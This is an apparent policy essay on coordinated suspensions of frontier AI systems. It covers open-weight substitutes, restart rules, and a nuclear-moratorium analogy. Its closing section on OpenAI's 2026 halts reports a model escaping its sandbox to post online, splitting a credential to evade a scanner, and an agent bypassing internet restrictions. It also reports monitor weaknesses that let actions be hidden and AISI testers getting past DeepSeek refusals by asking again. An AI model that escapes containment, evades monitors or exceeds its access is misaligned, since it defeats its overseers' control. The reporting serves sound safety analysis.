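For ordinary office work, r hardly matters because there is little danger that could move to open-weight models. It matters for people planning cyberattacks, who also have the strongest reason to switch. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

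Nobody has measured m for a joint suspension, but it has probably grown. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, whereas two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Companies can also switch to open models in an emergency. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with open models because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable mistook its work for an attack.

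ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) argues, to the contrary, that income lost by American companies in a slowdown wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese laboratories. But the article considers limits on development and delayed releases, under which American companies would keep selling their existing models. A joint suspension would withdraw those models, leaving customers with fewer alternatives.

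The number of available chips also limits m. Companies that host open models would have little spare capacity on the first day. But the suspended developers rent enormous numbers of chips, and if cloud providers could lease those chips to others, the suspension would free capacity to run substitutes for the suspended systems. Having Anthropic hand back cloud capacity during a suspension, as suggested earlier, would therefore backfire unless Google and Amazon agreed to leave the chips idle.

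### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI followed in July with an estimate for cyber skills, which put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these required 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them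 and none of the simulated networks had active defenders.

Later figures are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of a 6 to 7 month lag on cyber skills, and a September finding of a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

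A 90-day suspension would end before open models had closed a four-month gap. If a suspension lasted a year and open models kept improving at their recent pace, for the last eight months anyone could download a model about as capable as the suspended ones. With a seven-month gap, they could do so for the last five months. During that time, the signatories would still be losing income while the capability that worried them was freely available.

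Open models might not keep up that pace if the signatories closed public access, because that would limit distillation. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. That alone should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but the institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half. Without distillation, Chinese developers would probably need more than seven months to close a seven-month gap.

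The published lags may also be underestimates. Epoch AI compares models by release date, but American companies often keep their strongest models internal for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead. The extra lag matters most when a suspension covers internal systems, because open models are further behind those.

After the lag, there is a second delay before ordinary people can run such a model at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Hosting companies are therefore useful points of control at first, but become less useful as people become able to run the models at home.

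### What an open-weight developer can promise

Suppose Elm, an invented company that publishes its models' weights, wants to join Alder and Birch in a suspension. Closing its own hosted service would cost Elm income and achieve almost nothing, because its customers could get the same model elsewhere. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks do.

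Elm could also promise not to publish any new weights during the suspension. This is the easiest suspension commitment to check, because releases are public. A developer that wants to keep publishing small models could make a narrower promise to delay its next version. Either promise would keep open models from catching up with the suspended ones, so Elm would contribute most by holding back its strongest new models and could reasonably keep its existing service open.

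The penalty for publishing a suspended model's weights has to be calculated differently from the penalty for secretly running the model. A developer caught running it can stop, but one that publishes the weights can't take them back, even though everybody knows within hours. A bond against publication based on the developer's daily gain from cheating would be far too small, because the harm continues after the others find out.

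Elm can keep the ability to withdraw its model for longer by launching the hosted service first and publishing the weights some months later. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before it published the weights, so it could still have withheld them if a trigger had been met in the meantime.

The Chinese government could make such a promise for all its companies. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets China's recent proposal for new export controls as a signal that Beijing can shut off the flow of open models, though she doesn't think it is doing so now. A ban would affect only future releases.

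Frontier developers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. OpenAI could suspend GPT-6 Astra but not gpt-oss-120b, an open model it released in August 2025. That model is much weaker, scoring about 141 on Epoch AI's index against 158 for GPT-5.5. The Manhattan Institute's plan would make the problem larger. It would give laboratories the antitrust protection they want for safety cooperation if they published open versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation, but if a danger were discovered after release, nobody could suspend the model. Such a law should at least pause the release schedule during a joint suspension.

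### Hosts, cloud providers and chip suppliers

Most people who use a large open model don't own the machines to run it, so the companies that host it can end their access. A pledge could include the main hosts, but they have little reason to sign because a suspension of closed models would bring them customers. CBS News reported that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights.

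Governments could force the hosts to act. Lawfare reported in September that the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, 2026). A host could check the models on its servers against a list of digital fingerprints, but a customer can change a model's fingerprint by retraining it slightly. American rules also wouldn't reach hosts in other countries.

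A cloud provider that rents out whole machines often doesn't know which model a customer is running. Recent American rules apply to the customer rather than the model. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau posted a rule against supplying computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in third countries, and claimed that the practice had been illegal since 2023 (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*). ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips provide about two-fifths of China's AI computing power. It also warns that Chinese companies might rent in northern Virginia instead, because the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. The rule could slow the training of the next Chinese open model, but it doesn't stop other customers from renting machines to run the current one.

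Chip suppliers have even less influence over a short suspension, since withholding new chips doesn't affect those already sold. Chips that run only approved models would change this, but they would take years to replace the existing stock. The researchers who want a pause built into chips concede in Mint that governments might be unable to detect someone training a small model on a single computer, and running one is even easier to hide.

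### Is suspending the hosted systems still worthwhile?

The strongest evidence that open release makes a joint suspension unworkable comes from cybersecurity. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could exploit the delay between when a Firefox security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. If the American companies had all suspended their models that week, attackers could have kept using GLM 5.3, while defenders would have lost their best tools.

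A long suspension would also cut into the defenders' lead. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest systems to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar systems. A six-month suspension with no exemption for cyber defence would take away most of that time.

The best opposing argument is that the gravest dangers depend on scale. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the worst risk is AI systems building ever stronger successors, that current open models aren't intelligent enough to do this or able to work long enough on their own, and that laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power. The author works for a company that serves open models, which is a reason for some caution, but the point about computing power agrees with the Institute for Progress's estimate.

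danielms wants to stop the development of new frontier models and doesn't propose switching anything off. Still, the argument carries over well to internal use, because the systems that might build their successors are already running inside the laboratories. No open model can currently replace them, so m would be low for this kind of use, and suspending it would remove most of the danger. If open models caught up during a long halt, their owners would still need large data centres to use them in the same way, and large data centres are much easier to find than a few machines in an office.

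The trigger should therefore affect who has to join. A halt in response to systems that automate AI research can work with only the frontier developers. A halt in response to a new cyber capability must be shorter than the lag, or Elm and the main hosts must join too. Even then, it would only delay attackers from getting that capability.

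## Restarting after a joint suspension

If a joint suspension has to end before open models catch up, the companies need to agree in advance on how it ends. Agreement will be harder once some of them are losing far more money than others and each knows how soon its own system could return.

### Ways to end a suspension

A fixed date is the easiest restart condition to write. Customers can plan around it, and no company can hold up the others' return. But if Alder, Birch and Cedar stop for 90 days and the repair takes 120, their systems return with the flaw still in them. They could extend the halt, but that takes a new agreement, which the company losing the most money can refuse. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing the training of new models, made a similar objection to a six-month pause, that everyone would end up roughly where they started.

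Alaga and Schuett would require a system to pass a safety test before it restarts, which ties the restart to the danger that prompted the suspension. The companies then have to decide whether each system returns when it passes or all of them return together. Suppose Alder passes in week six and Birch fails. If systems return separately, Alder can take Birch's customers. If they return together, Birch can keep Alder offline by working slowly on its repairs, which might suit a company with other income. If evaluators can't tell whether a system is safe, as happened with GPT-6 Astra, the suspension continues indefinitely.

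Requiring every company's consent to restart gives each one a veto. If five companies each independently have a 90% chance of honestly concluding that a restart is safe, all five agree only 59% of the time, while at least four agree 92% of the time. Some vetoes would also be dishonest, since a trailing company that is catching up while the leaders are offline has a reason to keep finding risks, and it could ask for a side payment to stop. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that temporary moratoria can become permanent, while David Manheim doubted that a policy would survive once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. Under a unanimity rule, though, a single company can keep the suspension in force by disagreeing.

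The pledge could instead release everybody as soon as one party leaves. This protects companies from having to keep their systems offline while a rival takes their customers, but the suspension then lasts only until the least committed member leaves. If each of five companies has an independent 2% chance of leaving in any month, the suspension has a 74% chance of lasting three months and a 30% chance of lasting a year.

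In a gentler version based on the largest-group rule, the remaining companies recheck their joining conditions when one leaves, and only those whose conditions are no longer met may restart. In the earlier example, where Alder needed one other company and Birch and Cedar each needed two, Cedar's departure would release Birch and then Alder. If a fourth company had joined on Birch's terms, the other three would still be bound after Cedar left.

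### The race to restart

Suppose Alder has kept its servers reserved and can return in 2 days. Birch has encrypted its model's parameters, moved its engineers to safety work and left its chips idle, so it needs 21 days. If the suspension collapses without warning, Alder has 19 days to win over Birch's customers. Birch then permanently loses customers when the suspension ends, which is the loss the joint halt was meant to prevent.

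A notice period reduces the head start. If every company must announce a restart N days ahead, and Birch begins preparing when it hears, Alder's head start is

21 − max(2, N) days,

as long as N is no more than 21.

| Notice | Alder returns on | Birch returns on | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 2 | Day 21 | 19 days |
| 7 days | Day 7 | Day 21 | 14 days |
| 21 days | Day 21 | Day 21 | None |

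Without a notice period, Birch is worse off for having complied thoroughly. Expecting this, other companies will keep their systems ready to restart, and a system that can return in two days is also easy to run in secret. A notice period as long as the slowest company's preparation removes the advantage of staying ready. However, it also gives Cedar a reason to claim that it needs 60 days. The companies should therefore set the period before the suspension and store their systems in the same way, so that their preparation times are similar.

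A 21-day notice period that begins only after the halt has served its purpose would cost Anthropic about $3.9 billion in lost revenue at its recent rate. If the suspension ends in an orderly way, the notice period can run while evaluators finish their checks. A company that leaves early should serve the full notice period, and its bond should stay in escrow until the period ends.

### Progress that builds up during the halt

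Research can continue after the products go offline. If a three-month suspension slows research to half speed, each company finishes with about six weeks of unreleased progress, which it can release all at once. If the suspension covers only public access and research continues at full speed, three months of progress builds up. If a company also moves its idle customer-serving chips to research and that research runs at one and a half times its normal speed, it accumulates four and a half months of progress, so a badly drafted suspension could speed up development.

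Critics think pausing AI training is counterproductive because progress would jump when the pause ends. As Astral Codex Ten sets out the argument, chips keep improving during the pause, and companies then use them to build much stronger models at once. Gradual progress seems safer, because people can find and fix faults while the systems are still fairly simple. Nora Belrose added that progress in countries outside a pause would create pressure to lift it quickly, making a gradual return harder.

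The reply is that a company working at half speed makes six weeks of progress in three months instead of about twelve. Its best model is weaker than it would have been without the halt, and only the size of the jump is worse. A six-week jump isn't unusual. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026 and Fable 5.2 seven weeks later, on November 9. The critics' argument is stronger for long suspensions, since a year at half speed would produce a six-month jump.

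A suspension can also be useful if companies spend the time on safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and safeguards during its current training delay, and that it says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total is the company's own count and doesn't show how serious the issues were. Astral Codex Ten accepts that extra time for safety research is a benefit but notes that researchers need advanced models to experiment on. A suspension should therefore let safety researchers keep using the suspended systems under supervision.

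### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The best historical case of a joint halt that ended in a race is the moratorium on nuclear testing. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its offer, but he kept to it anyway, and none of the three countries tested again for nearly three years. They had not signed a treaty or agreed on inspections or a condition for restarting.

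The Geneva talks made slow progress, mainly because the two sides disagreed about inspecting underground tremors that could be bombs or earthquakes. In August 1959 the United States extended its testing halt to December 31, and Britain followed. Time reported that the Soviet Union then announced it would not test until somebody else did. Under this conditional pledge, the United States would take the blame if it tested first.

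In December Eisenhower did not extend the moratorium again. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. The Soviets had promised not to resume testing first. Neither side tested for another 20 months.

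Those promises were under strain throughout. The weapons establishments pushed hard for new tests, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned*, and Burr and Montford (2003) describe pressure on both Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, to allow tests of small battlefield weapons. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. As Time worded the Soviet pledge, one French test was enough to release Moscow from it.

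The Soviet Union prepared to resume testing while still observing the halt. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading weapons designers, later recalled that Khrushchev told the scientists in July 1961 that tests would start again, and that he objected. In September, American intelligence agencies concluded that pressure from the Soviet military had been growing (State Department, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*). They thought Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume first, which would have let the Soviet Union test without taking the blame. Khrushchev had publicly vowed for months not to resume testing unilaterally, according to Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961).

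At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing the crisis over Berlin. The Kennedy White House called this a pretext. The first Soviet test followed on September 1, and American monitors had detected the eleventh by September 17. Over about two months the Soviet Union set off more than 50 bombs, including one of roughly 50 megatons on October 30, the largest ever exploded. It must have begun preparing the series before the announcement, because the two days between the announcement and the first test were too short.

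Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. He said the United States had been "forced reluctantly" to resume, according to a newspaper report preserved by Papers Past. American atmospheric tests resumed only in April 1962. The Soviet Union had a head start of two weeks over the first American test, a small underground explosion, and nearly eight months over the large American atmospheric series. The United States carried out 96 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

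Eisenhower's promise to give notice before resuming tests didn't help, because only the United States had made one. Neither side had agreed to stop designing weapons, so both ended the moratorium with designs they wanted to test. The intelligence estimate suggested that the Soviets might want to test weapons they had already stockpiled, much as an AI developer might release a backlog of stronger models after a suspension. A long mandatory notice period would have reduced the Soviet head start, though the Americans might have treated the notice as the end of the moratorium.

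The nuclear testing moratorium kept three powers from testing for 34 months with almost nothing in writing, which is more encouraging than its ending suggests. But the parties could detect large atmospheric tests within a day or so, whereas an AI company could restart a model for its own staff without anyone outside noticing. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

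### How OpenAI decided to restart in 2026

OpenAI's halts in 2026 were unilateral, but they covered internal use of finished models as well as training. OpenAI ended each one because it judged its own safeguards good enough.

One halt involved a model built to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI's staff used on a limited basis. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post results on a public website. In another case, it split an access credential in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to follow instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged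 the misses to be minor, though one was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, had it not timed out. OpenAI also acknowledged that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so some of the improvement may have been luck.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reviewed each task separately before letting it resume and gave priority to safety research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports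 that work on customer products continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest planned training run restarted on August 28, once the company had put its new security requirements in place.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that days before OpenAI described its pause in August, Anthropic had said its own most capable models didn't need to be paused as long as the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Under a joint pledge, the two companies would have had to settle that disagreement before either could restart.

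On September 20, 23 days after the largest run resumed, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further by attacking it before restarting. The agent's training run would not resume. The Chinese news site Qianlong reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the public API were unaffected.

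Training and internal use resumed on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI had used its own agents to attack the research environment. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they exploited. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a more difficult route. OpenAI published this evidence 22 days after the restart, on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

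METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher into OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But they examined the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, and they had not verified the repairs when they published in late October. Neither organisation had any say in when OpenAI restarted.

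| Halt | What stopped | OpenAI's evidence for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, ended before July 20 | Internal use | Replays of earlier incidents |
| July and August | Some tool use in research clusters, then some training | Its own new security requirements |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Repairs made after attacks by its own agents |

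The September incident suggests that OpenAI's August restart test was too weak, though its monitors did notice the escape. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping again and for publishing enough detail to allow this criticism. But in a joint suspension, its rivals would also have been relying on its August judgment.

### Anthropic's open-ended delay

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei wrote that the company would delay further if its safety and security work had not gone far enough by then, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. This condition is better than a date alone because it ties the restart to the work, but Anthropic hasn't published a standard that the work must meet. Smaller research projects continue, and the company has separately limited internal use of one model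 while testing it.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is some protection against an outright lie, but it wouldn't help outsiders judge whether the company's security is good enough to resume. If Anthropic's rivals had paused on the same terms, each company would have to trust the others' judgments of their own readiness.

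### Terms for a restart

The trigger holder, as an outside judge, should run the same restart test on each company's system, using the exact version that will return to service, and publish the results before the restart. The companies should agree on the test before they suspend, because afterwards each will prefer a test its own system can pass.

A fixed return date, which trigger holders can vote to postpone, can keep a difficult test from making a suspension endless. For example, systems that pass could return on day 90 unless two of the three trigger holders vote for another 30 days. Systems that fail would stay offline, but a company couldn't hold the others back by delaying its repairs. If the holders couldn't reach a decision, the systems that passed would return. A rule that kept every system offline until the holders agreed would be safer, but fewer companies would sign it.

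Each company should restore service gradually, for example by serving 10% of its earlier use for two weeks, 40% for the next two, and then all of it. A serious fault would then show up while most customers were still on other systems. Anthropic's two suspended models also came back in steps. The percentages should limit each company's volume but not assign it customers, because competitors who divided up the returning customers would risk an antitrust case. Belrose's point about outside rivals applies here too, since the companies would be tempted to skip stages if non-members were catching up.

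Limiting the backlog of unreleased progress is harder. Eisenhower's exception for laboratory work left research unrestricted, and a pledge that doesn't mention research does the same. The companies could idle the chips that served customers and stop using the suspended models for research on their successors, and inspectors could check both. They can't stop researchers from having ideas, so some progress will still build up.

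The pledge could also let only the suspended versions return at first. A waiting period for newer models won't reduce the backlog by itself, because research speeds up again after the restart. A company that finished the halt with six weeks of unreleased progress, then did research at full speed during a six-week waiting period, would have twelve weeks of unreleased progress. It would be better to require companies to release their intermediate versions one at a time, with a safety test before each.
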